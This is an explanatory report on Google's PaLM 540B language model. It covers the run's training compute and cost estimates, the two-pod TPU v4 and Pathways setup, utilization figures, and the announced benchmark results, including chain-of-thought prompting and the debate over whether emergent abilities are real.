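# PaLM 540B: Google's 2022 language-model training run on 6,144 TPU v4 chips

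## What was PaLM, and how large was its training run?

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) is a large language model that Google announced on 4 April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. In Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) called this the largest TPU system used for training up to then. The run took about 2.5×10^24 arithmetic operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that first made very large language models widely known. No larger training run was publicly known when PaLM came out.

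Google also disclosed more about the run than most leading developers disclose about theirs today. It published the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the number of chips and how long they ran, so outsiders can calculate the size of the run and check it.

### A model that predicts the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given some text, PaLM computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

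PaLM is a Transformer, the neural-network design that most language models share. It is "decoder-only", meaning that it predicts each token using only the tokens before it. It is also dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token, whereas sparse models use only a fraction of theirs. AlgorithmWatch's *PaLM* (2023) described the model's 540 billion parameters as a new record, but that is true only among dense models. Google's own GLaM, a sparse model from late 2021, had more than a trillion.

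Training begins with nearly random parameters. The software feeds the model real text and checks the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The software then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of text.

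Google trained PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, to see the effect of size alone. "PaLM" without a number usually means the largest model, as it does here.

The training text came to 780 billion tokens, or about 585 billion words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. Narang and Chowdhery describe a mixture of web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code from GitHub. About 22% of the text (170 billion tokens) was in languages other than English, and 5% (39 billion tokens) was code. The vocabulary suits code and arithmetic because it preserves all whitespace, which carries meaning in languages such as Python, and splits every number into single digits, so that 2022 becomes four tokens. It breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes, so no text is lost.

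### Counting the operations

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute: the total number of operations, counted in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second is a speed. The two are easy to confuse, because writers often abbreviate both as "FLOPS".)

For a dense model a simple formula comes close to the total:

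training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations training performs on each parameter for each token. To make its prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Learning from the error then requires a backward pass through the network, which takes four more: two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to work out how the parameter should change. The formula leaves out some smaller items, chiefly comparing tokens with one another inside the Transformer, but they add little in a model with this many parameters.

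Training PaLM took about 6 × 540×10^9 parameters × 780×10^9 tokens, or 2.53×10^24 operations. By calculation, a single TPU v4 chip running continuously at its peak of 275 trillion operations a second would take about 290 years to perform them.

The models before PaLM were much smaller by this measure. The figures below for GPT-3 and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs. The figure for DeepMind's Gopher comes from Lennart Heim, who studies the role of computing power in AI governance. The last column is a calculation.

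| Model | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | PaLM's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 | 8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6×10^23 | 2.9 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 6.3×10^23 | 4 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 | 1 |

Megatron-Turing NLG is the interesting row. It had almost as many parameters as PaLM and used about a third of the compute. Run backwards, the formula gives it some 270 billion tokens of text against PaLM's 780 billion, so nearly the whole difference lies in the data. Against GPT-3, Google raised both: about three times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens. (Whether even 780 billion tokens were enough for a model this large is a question that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had raised a few days before the announcement.)

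### Chip-hours and cost

According to the PaLM paper, as quoted by Heim, the training run used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, including some downtime and repeated steps. The total is 8,404,992 chip-hours, and the run lasted 64 days if the two periods did not overlap.

Training compute can also be estimated from these chip-hours, but the result is about 50% higher than the formula's. Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.5272×10^24 FLOP for PaLM, which is exactly what the formula gives. The note beside that figure, however, cites the chip-hours and a utilization of 46.2%, the share of peak speed that went into the model's own arithmetic. Multiplying the chip-hours by the peak speed and by 46.2% gives 3.8×10^24 FLOP. The gap probably arises because 46.2% describes the full system at its working speed, while the hours also include time when chips stood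 idle or repeated work. Averaged over all the hours booked, the useful share works out to about 30%. The formula is the better guide to the size of the run, since it counts only the work that went into the finished model.

Google has not said what the run cost. Heim estimated that renting the computing power from a commercial cloud would have cost more than $11 million, within a range of $9 million to $17 million. That range works out to $1.07 to $2.02 per chip-hour. The upper end is close to the $2 an hour that Heim quotes as the on-demand price of a TPU v3, the previous generation.

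But Google did not rent the chips. It designed them, owned them and went on using them afterwards. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore charge a training run only with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. Applied to PaLM, their method goes like this:

- Google does not sell TPUs, so the price of a chip is itself an estimate. Cottier and colleagues take $5,176 for a TPU v4, midway (as a geometric mean) between $2,203 to manufacture one and $12,119 for a comparable graphics chip on the market.
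- The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.64, and the network between servers by 1.23. The result is about $10,400 per chip.
- Hardware loses value as better hardware appears, at a rate that works out at about 32% of its value for a year of use. PaLM's chip-hours equal some 960 chips running for a year.

That works out to $3.2 million if the chips were new when training began and $2.3 million if they were a year old. Electricity averaged 9% of the total in the sample that Cottier and colleagues studied, and adding it at that rate would bring the sum to roughly $2.5 million to $3.5 million. Using the same method, they estimated $40 million for GPT-4.

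The two approaches differ by a factor of three or more for the same run. Part of the gap arises because a rental price has to cover the provider's buildings, staff, idle machines and profit. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-based estimates were about twice as high on average, and they expect such estimates to overstate the cost for developers that own their hardware. The rest of the gap may come from uncertainty about the price of a TPU. Using the market price of the comparable graphics chip instead of the midpoint raises PaLM's estimated hardware cost to $7.6 million, which is still below Heim's range. Epoch AI's earlier report, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), also used hardware prices and warned that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

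Both figures cover only the final training run, not the full cost of repeating the project. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring the total computing for a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. In the four projects they examined closely, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. Buying 6,144 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $64 million, calculated from the prices above.

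### Was it a record?

Heim called PaLM the most compute-intensive model known at the time of its publication. Of the earlier language models in the table above, the closest had used about a third as much compute.

One entry in *Compute-intensive models* would narrow PaLM's lead. Epoch lists FLAN 137B, a Google model from September 2021, at 2.0×10^24 operations, which would leave PaLM ahead by less than a quarter. That figure looks too high. It is based on the underlying model, a version of Google's LaMDA, going through all 2.49 trillion tokens in its dataset. Narang and Chowdhery say that Google trained LaMDA on a single TPU v3 pod, which has 1,024 chips. By this report's calculation, the pod would have needed 188 days for that many operations with every chip at its peak of 123 trillion operations a second, and a full year at half that speed. Training more likely used only part of the dataset.

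PaLM's rank after April 2022 depends on what counts as a training run. In June, Google published Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text. Epoch estimates Minerva's total compute at 2.74×10^24 operations, more than PaLM's. The further training used 1,024 chips for 696 hours, or 8.5% of PaLM's chip-hours, and Epoch assumes the chips were as productive as before. Counting the 26 billion tokens used in the further training gives a smaller increase of 3.3% by the formula, for a calculated total of 2.6×10^24. Minerva ranks above PaLM by either method, because the total for any model built on PaLM includes all of PaLM's compute. Even Flan-PaLM, which Google made in October 2022 with 0.2% more compute, ranks above PaLM. This is a reasonable way to rank finished models by all the compute that went into them, but Minerva's additional training was a smaller run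 than PaLM's, and PaLM kept its rank among runs that started from scratch.

It is unclear whether GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, used more training compute than PaLM. Epoch estimates 2.58×10^24 FLOP, 2% more than PaLM, but marks the figure as speculative. OpenAI has not published the inputs for a proper calculation, and the estimate is too uncertain for a 2% difference to be meaningful. The dates don't show that PaLM came first, either. GPT-3.5 came out in November 2022, but OpenAI said then that the series had finished training early that year, at about the time Google was finishing PaLM.

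GPT-4 clearly surpassed PaLM in training compute. Epoch estimates that it took 2.1×10^25 operations, with a 90% interval from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25, so even the bottom of the range is three times PaLM's total. OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, eleven months after Google announced PaLM, but the system card, the safety document released with the model, dates the end of training to August 2022. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days, so it must have started around May 2022, within weeks of the PaLM announcement. Leaving GPT-3.5 aside, PaLM's record for a single run stood for almost a year if models are dated by publication, but for under five months if they are dated by the end of training, when OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4.

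### The size of runs since

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, four times PaLM's total. Many of those figures are guesses based on test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tests it on models whose training compute is known. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch's data was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5×10^26, 200 times PaLM's total.

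In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 200-fold increase from PaLM to Grok 4 in a little over three years fits that rate almost exactly. Extrapolating at the same rate puts the largest runs at about 5×10^27 floating-point operations by December 2026. Either growth has slowed or the larger runs are not public, and we can't tell which from Epoch's list because it depends on what developers disclose.

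Grok 5 may be larger, but it has not been released. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that Musk announced a model with 6 trillion parameters in November 2025 and said in April 2026 that one with 10 trillion was also in training. Calculating a model's training compute requires not only its parameter count but also the number of training tokens and, if the model is sparse, the share of parameters used for each token.

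By contrast, most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new marks for capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is 40 times PaLM's total but only a fifth of Grok 4's. The report draws on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches before any later training by trial and reward. Kaplan attributes the models' efficiency to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the operation count includes that later training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more.

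Hardware has advanced more than these figures show. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. By this report's calculation, that would equal about 190 PaLM-sized runs a month, or one every four hours.

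## How did Google train one model on 6,144 chips, and how fully were they used?

Google put a complete copy of PaLM on 3,072 chips in each of two pods. The pods processed different text and combined their results after every step. At full speed, utilization was 46.2%, higher than Google could find for any earlier model of this kind. Over all the booked time it was about 30%, and the published sources explain only part of the difference.

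### Three ways to divide the work

PaLM was far too large for one chip. At two bytes each, its 540 billion parameters take up 1,080 gigabytes. A TPU v4 has about 34 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need 32 chips. Training also needs memory for the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter.

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, Google's paper on the machine, distinguish three ways of spreading such a job over many chips:

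- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips runs the same model on different examples and then shares its gradient with the others.
- In model parallelism, several chips share each large matrix multiplication. They have to exchange partial results in layer after layer, so they need a very fast network.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the chip with the next ones.

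A pipeline leaves chips idle at the start and end of each batch. The last chip waits for the first results to arrive, and later the first chip waits while the others finish. Cutting the batch into many small pieces shortens the idle time but doesn't remove it. With S stages and M equal pieces, the share of time chips are idle is (S − 1) / (M + S − 1), or 19% for 16 stages and 64 pieces.

Avoiding pipelines makes training faster only when the network is fast enough for the model. In *Pathways*, Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 TPU cores (a chip has two), both with a four-stage pipeline and with model parallelism instead. The pipeline processed 133,700 tokens a second and model parallelism 125,700, because model parallelism lost more time to communication between chips than the pipeline lost to idling.

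Google avoided pipeline parallelism for PaLM. Narang and Chowdhery say it used data parallelism between the two pods, and both data and model parallelism within each. Megatron-Turing NLG, by contrast, used pipelines across its 2,240 NVIDIA A100 chips.

### One training step

A single step of PaLM's training went roughly like this:

1. Each pod received half of the batch. At its largest, a batch held about 4 million tokens.
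2. Inside the pod, groups of chips took different examples, and the chips in a group shared the matrix multiplications. They computed the predictions and the loss, then worked backwards through the layers to get the gradient.
3. The chips combined their gradients over the pod's own network, which gave one gradient for that half of the batch.
4. The pods sent each other their gradients over the data-center network, the slower general network that connects Google's machines.
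5. Both pods applied the same combined update. Their copies of the model therefore stayed identical, and the next step could begin.

The amount of data the pods exchange in the fourth stage depends on the number of parameters, not on the amount of text. Barham and colleagues measured 457 gigabytes for a model with 64 billion parameters and 1,030 gigabytes for one with 136 billion. With a larger batch, the exchange takes a smaller share of training time because the pods compute more between exchanges.

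Those two models were the trial run for this method. Barham and colleagues trained each on two "islands" (sets of chips that each have their own fast network) and compared the speed with that of a single island twice the size. The two islands reached about 97% of the single island's throughput, so crossing the data-center network reduced throughput by about 3%. The smaller model reached 97.2% with 512 chips in each island. (The main text says 512 cores, but the appendix lists 128 hosts per island, which makes 512 chips at four per host.) PaLM had four times as many parameters as the larger test model, and the trial doesn't show exactly how much the exchange would reduce throughput at that size.

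### What Pathways added

Before Pathways, a large training program usually ran as identical copies, one on each host (an ordinary computer that feeds work to a few chips). This is fast because each host sends instructions only to its own chips. But JAX, Google's framework for writing such programs, could move data between TPUs only over a pod's own network, so a single JAX program could not span two pods.

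Pathways replaced the many copies with one controlling program that can place work on any chip in any pod. A single controller sends its instructions over the data-center network, and in older systems of this type the chips often sat idle waiting for them. Barham and colleagues addressed this with asynchronous dispatch. In most machine-learning programs, the size of each result is known before it is computed, so the hosts can reserve memory and prepare later computations while earlier ones are still running. The next computation is then ready when a chip finishes the current one.

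The controller also has to start whole groups of chips together, which engineers call gang scheduling. A TPU runs one program at a time and cannot interrupt it. If two programs each need the same two chips, and each chip starts a different program, both programs wait forever for the other chip. Pathways prevents this with one scheduler per island, which runs programs in the same order on every chip.

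This coordination takes time, which slows very short computations. On 2,048 TPUs, a computation had to last at least 35 milliseconds for Pathways to match ordinary JAX. One full-size PaLM step took about 18 seconds by calculation, roughly 500 times that minimum.

### The network inside a pod

The pod's own network made model parallelism practical at this scale. Each TPU v4 chip has six links, which connect it to its neighbors left and right, front and back, and above and below. Each link carries 50 gigabytes a second in either direction. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, forming a three-dimensional torus, so every chip has six neighbors.

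A rack holds a cube of 4×4×4 chips, and a pod has 64 such cubes. Copper cables link the chips within a rack. Optical fibers link the racks through 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. When a job starts, the mirrors turn to connect whichever cubes are free, wherever they are. If a rack breaks, another can take its place without rewiring. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues put the optical parts at under 5% of the system's cost and under 3% of its power.

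These switches may explain why Google used only 3,072 of the 4,096 chips in each pod, though none of the sources gives Google's reason. A job on all 4,096 chips needs all 1,024 hosts to work at once. If each host is up 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, that happens only 36% of the time, by calculation. A job on 3,072 chips needs 48 of the 64 cubes, which leaves 16 spare, so it can almost always run. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues write that jobs of the smaller size are much easier to schedule in practice. In *Resiliency at Scale*, a paper on running these machines, Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024) report that availability stays high up to about 50 cubes, just above PaLM's 48, and falls beyond that.

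The remaining quarter of each pod could run other jobs. A slide by Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, shows six pods at one moment during the PaLM run, with some chips running PaLM, some running other jobs and some unassigned.

### How much of the peak speed went into the model

Google introduced a measure called model FLOPs utilization (MFU) with PaLM. It compares the speed at which a system actually trains with the speed it would reach if every chip ran at its peak and did nothing but the model's own arithmetic:

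MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Each of PaLM's 6,144 chips could perform at most 275 trillion operations a second, for a combined peak of 1.69×10^18. The system processed 238,300 tokens a second, according to Leon Ericsson's blog summary of the PaLM paper. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that comes to 7.72×10^17 operations a second, or 45.7% of the peak. The published 46.2% also includes attention, the work of comparing tokens with one another. Google Cloud's formula for its own training jobs counts attention as an additional 12 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × length of the text operations per token.

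The other published figure, 57.8%, is hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which counts every operation the chips performed. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and keeping them all would take too much memory, so the software discards many of them and recomputes them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from 6 operations per parameter to 8. PaLM's two figures differ by a factor of 1.25, which implies about 7.5 operations, so the chips repeated roughly three quarters of the forward pass. Repeating more work raises HFU even if training gets no faster, so MFU is the better basis for comparison.

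Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* sets PaLM beside three earlier models:

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | NVIDIA V100 | 21% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 NVIDIA A100 | 30% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |

Google itself warns that PaLM's figure is not directly comparable with the others, because PaLM has a slightly different design. Each layer of a Transformer has two parts: attention, and a feedforward network that processes each token separately. In a standard layer the feedforward network has to wait for the output of attention. In PaLM both start from the same input and the layer adds up their results:

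standard: y = x + feedforward(x + attention(x))

PaLM: y = x + feedforward(x) + attention(x)

(Both lines leave out a rescaling of the inputs.) The software can then merge the first multiplications of the two parts into one larger operation, which suits the chips. Ericsson puts the gain at 15%. Dividing 46.2% by 1.15 gives about 40%, so on this rough calculation the design accounts for less than half of PaLM's lead over Gopher.

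Google's own benchmarks support this. Standard models reached 44% to 56% utilization on 64 to 2,048 TPU v4 chips, though these were speed tests on synthetic text and Google did not train the models to completion. NVIDIA's A100 chips reached 32% to 39% in comparable tests, after Google adjusted the published figures to exclude repeated work.

### The booked time

At 238,300 tokens a second, training on 780 billion tokens takes 38 days. Google booked 8.4 million chip-hours, which equals 57 days on all 6,144 chips. The other 19 days, a third of the booked capacity, therefore went to something other than full-speed training of the finished model, so utilization falls from 46% to about 30% when measured over all the booked time.

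Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues nevertheless write that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak "over 50 days", which is the 1,200 hours for which Google booked both pods. At that speed, PaLM would have processed 1.03 trillion tokens in 50 days, a third more than its training text contained, even without the further 14 days on a single pod. The 57.8% must therefore be the speed while training was running well, not an average over the 50 days, unless the chips spent about a quarter of that time on work that Google later threw away.

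Google gives no breakdown of the downtime and repeated steps. All the chips have to finish each step together, so one failed process stops the whole job, as Zu and colleagues explain. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Google later put the wait for replacement machines at ten minutes or more per failure. Short stops like these don't add up to 19 days. At ten minutes each, it would take some 2,700 failures, or more than 40 a day, to fill the gap.

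Repeated steps come partly from loss spikes, moments when the loss suddenly jumps. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports roughly 20 of them for PaLM. Each time, Google went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the text that had set it off. Twenty restarts would therefore repeat about 2,000 steps, or about ten hours of training at full speed. Even if each restart took several more hours, spikes would explain only a small part of the gap. Longer stoppages and slower running probably explain most of it. For instance, batches were smaller early in training, so the exchange between pods took up a larger share of each step's time. Google has not said how much of PaLM's training took place during the 14 days on one pod, so their effect on the gap is also unknown.

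Skipping text may not cure the underlying problem either. In an experiment reported in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch with an unusually high loss and restored an earlier state of the optimizer, the software that turns gradients into updates, but the spikes later returned. The researchers concluded that the instability lay in the model and the optimizer, and that individual batches only revealed it. Their setup differed from PaLM's, but the finding would fit the fact that PaLM's run needed the same remedy 20 times.

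Spikes are still a problem for large runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports them throughout the training of an open 375-billion-parameter model. In the first phase, 69% of spike episodes occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

### Later runs

Training runs since PaLM have reported both higher and lower utilization. In 2024, ByteDance reported an MFU of 55.2% for MegaScale, its system for training on more than 12,000 NVIDIA chips. The same year, Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 NVIDIA chips.

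Apertus, a more recent open model, used its chips less fully. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74×10^24 operations and about 6 million hours on NVIDIA GH200 chips, not counting downtime. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists a peak of 31.68×10^15 operations a second for 32 of these chips. These figures imply a utilization of about 32%, compared with the comparable figure of 46% for PaLM. The developers also estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That implies a utilization of 21%, compared with 30% for PaLM over its booked time.

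Google has since reported much less lost time for later models. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput, the share of normal training progress that remains after failures and recovery. It was 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which ran on several pods of the newer TPU v5p in more than one data center. The nearest equivalent for PaLM is 38 days out of 57, or 66%, although that figure also counts slow running as a loss. Gemini 1.0 and PaLM both trained on TPU v4 chips, so the chips alone can't explain why PaLM lost so much more.

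Pathways partly explains the high figure for Gemini 2.5. The model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the single controller made recovery simple to build. When some chips fail, training continues on the rest at about 97% of normal speed and loses tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more in earlier runs.

Google also offers Pathways to its cloud customers, but the single controller is less efficient for training small models. *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs* (2026) compares Pathways with software that coordinates the chips locally, using reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems. On 4 to 128 chips, Pathways needed between 1.27 and 2.77 times as many chip-hours to reach the same score. Barham and colleagues found in 2022 that the overhead of central control disappears only when each computation is long enough, and computations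 for small models are much shorter than PaLM's were.

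## What did Google say that scale had improved, and has it held up?

PaLM set the records that Google announced, but the effect of scale is less certain. Google drew its trend from only three model sizes, and researchers still disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in ability were real. Small amounts of further training also raised the scores within months, so size was not the only limit on them.

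### The announced results

Google relied mainly on few-shot evaluation: the prompt contains a few solved examples, then a new question, and the model's parameters stay as they are. Narang and Chowdhery made four main claims:

- On 28 of 29 widely used English tasks, PaLM beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models, including GPT-3, Gopher and DeepMind's Chinchilla.
- On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, its average score was higher than that of people who tried the same tasks.
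- With eight worked examples, it solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The earlier best was 55%.
- In writing code, it matched Codex 12B, an OpenAI model specially trained for programming, after training on 50 times less Python.

The count of 28 does not distinguish narrow wins from wide ones. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists PaLM's scores beside Chinchilla's. PaLM led by 81.4% to 73.2% on few-shot trivia questions, but by only 82.3% to 81.8% on a test of physical common sense.

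People did better than PaLM on many BIG-bench tasks, which the average doesn't show. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, written by 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024). Researchers later picked out 23 of the hardest and called them BIG-Bench Hard. No model with published results, including PaLM, had beaten the average human rater on these tasks by answering directly, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023).

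The code result shows a saving in training data but not in computing. PaLM has 45 times as many parameters as Codex 12B, so it needs about 45 times as many operations for each token of training text. By this calculation, the two models used roughly the same amount of computing on Python. Google attributes the data saving to large models carrying over more of what they learn from ordinary text and other programming languages. Google also trained a version of PaLM further on Python, called PaLM-Coder, which repaired 82.1% of a set of broken C programs, compared with the previous best of 71.7%. A program counted as repaired as long as it compiled.

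### Chain-of-thought prompting

The GSM8K result depended on chain-of-thought prompting, a new method in which each example in the prompt shows the working as well as the question and final answer given in a standard few-shot prompt. One example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) concerns a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first includes the steps: two cans of three make six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.

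The model then writes out steps for the new problem too. Each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so it can use an intermediate result instead of having to produce the answer at once. The effect on GSM8K depended heavily on size:

| PaLM version | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
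| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Using a calculator program to redo the arithmetic in the model's solutions raised the last figure to 58.6%, which is probably the 58% that Google announced. The earlier record, which also used a calculator, came from a version of GPT-3 trained on 7,500 problems, with a second system to check its solutions. PaLM needed only eight examples, which is more impressive than its three-point lead. Tay and colleagues later measured 54.9% for PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting, so that lead is not much larger than the variation between tests.

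A newer version of Codex outperformed PaLM in the original experiments, scoring 63.1% with the same kind of prompt and 65.4% with the calculator.

To find out why the method works, Wei, Wang and colleagues tested some variations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no written reasoning. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as the standard prompt, so the gain seems to come from writing out the steps before the answer.

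Google also examined 45 problems that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM got wrong. Twenty of the errors came from misreading the question, 18 from leaving out one step, and seven from other causes. The 540-billion-parameter model correctly solved a substantial share of the problems in each group. For instance, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted the feet to 48 inches and got 8.

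### A straight line and a sudden jump

Google made two claims about what happens as models grow. The first was that the average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, so multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not yet leveled off.

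The second is that scale unlocks new capabilities, and on some tasks the largest model did far better than the scores of the two smaller ones would suggest. The table below uses scores from Wei, Wang and colleagues, all with standard prompts. The last column is calculated by extending a straight line through the first two scores, with model size on a logarithmic scale.

| Test | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, if on the line |
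|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date Understanding (from BIG-bench) | 12.9% | 29.8% | 49.0% | 47.7% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 4.2% | 7.3% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| SingleOp (arithmetic in one step) | 41.8% | 87.9% | 94.1% | 136.6% |

MultiArith shows how both claims can be true. The largest model scored 32 points above the line, but a jump that size on one task out of 58 would raise the average by only half a point. Other tasks, such as SingleOp, pull the average down as their scores approach 100%. MultiArith and SingleOp are two of the four parts of the MAWPS test, on which the three PaLM models averaged 26.2%, 61.8% and 79.2%. The jump in MultiArith can't be seen in those averages.

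The straight line itself is weak evidence. In *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model* (2022), the AI researcher Stella Biderman questioned drawing straight lines through three data points on logarithmic plots, and called using such plots to fill in other values "extremely suspicious". Any two points lie on a line, so a third provides only one check. Google could add that Gopher and Chinchilla followed a similar pattern. That supports the narrow claim that there was no plateau up to 540 billion parameters, but it is little evidence about larger models. The line must eventually flatten, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

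Outside Google, the forum post *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared PaLM's results with a trend projected from GPT-3. Its author thought PaLM looked below the trend after allowing for two years of better algorithms, but warned that the projection relied on shaky scaling laws and several hunches.

### Are the jumps real?

Sudden jumps matter because nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs well above chance.

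PaLM gave Wei, Tay and colleagues one of their best examples. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI had suggested that GPT-3's design might be to blame, because it processes text in only one direction. PaLM does too, but its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance. Wei, Tay and colleagues also sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed many on which only a PaLM model had scored above chance. On dozens of others, even PaLM did no better than chance.

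Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring can create such jumps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the chance of success is p^10:

- At p = 0.60, the model gets 0.6% of answers right.
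- At p = 0.75, it gets 5.6% right.
- At p = 0.90, it gets 35% right.

The model's accuracy on each step rises by 15 points both times, but its overall score rises by 5 points and then by 29. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would more likely than not score zero and seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other requiring the model to give the right choice the highest probability. They could not rescore PaLM because Google had not released its outputs.

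PaLM's published scores allow a rough check. In their simple model, the loss on each token falls by a fixed percentage whenever the model grows by a given factor. The negative logarithm of the score should then fall by that percentage too, however many tokens the answer has. For Date Understanding, it fell by 41% from the small model to the middle one and by 41% again from the middle to the largest, almost exactly as predicted. For MultiArith, it fell by 17% and then by 67%. All-or-nothing scoring on its own therefore doesn't explain the MultiArith jump, at least in this simple model. But lucky guesses may have inflated the two low scores, and three model sizes are too few to be conclusive.

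Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that on six tasks the loss improved while the score stayed at chance, but on three tasks that allowed partial credit, the score still jumped.

Later work also finds jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the right choice, instead of counting right answers. That probability still began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

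Chance may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained to add numbers, with only the random seed changed between runs. The seed sets such things as the starting parameters. The models fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers, even under a continuous score. Google published only one PaLM of each size, so a jump from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters could partly reflect a lucky run at the larger size or an unlucky one at the smaller.

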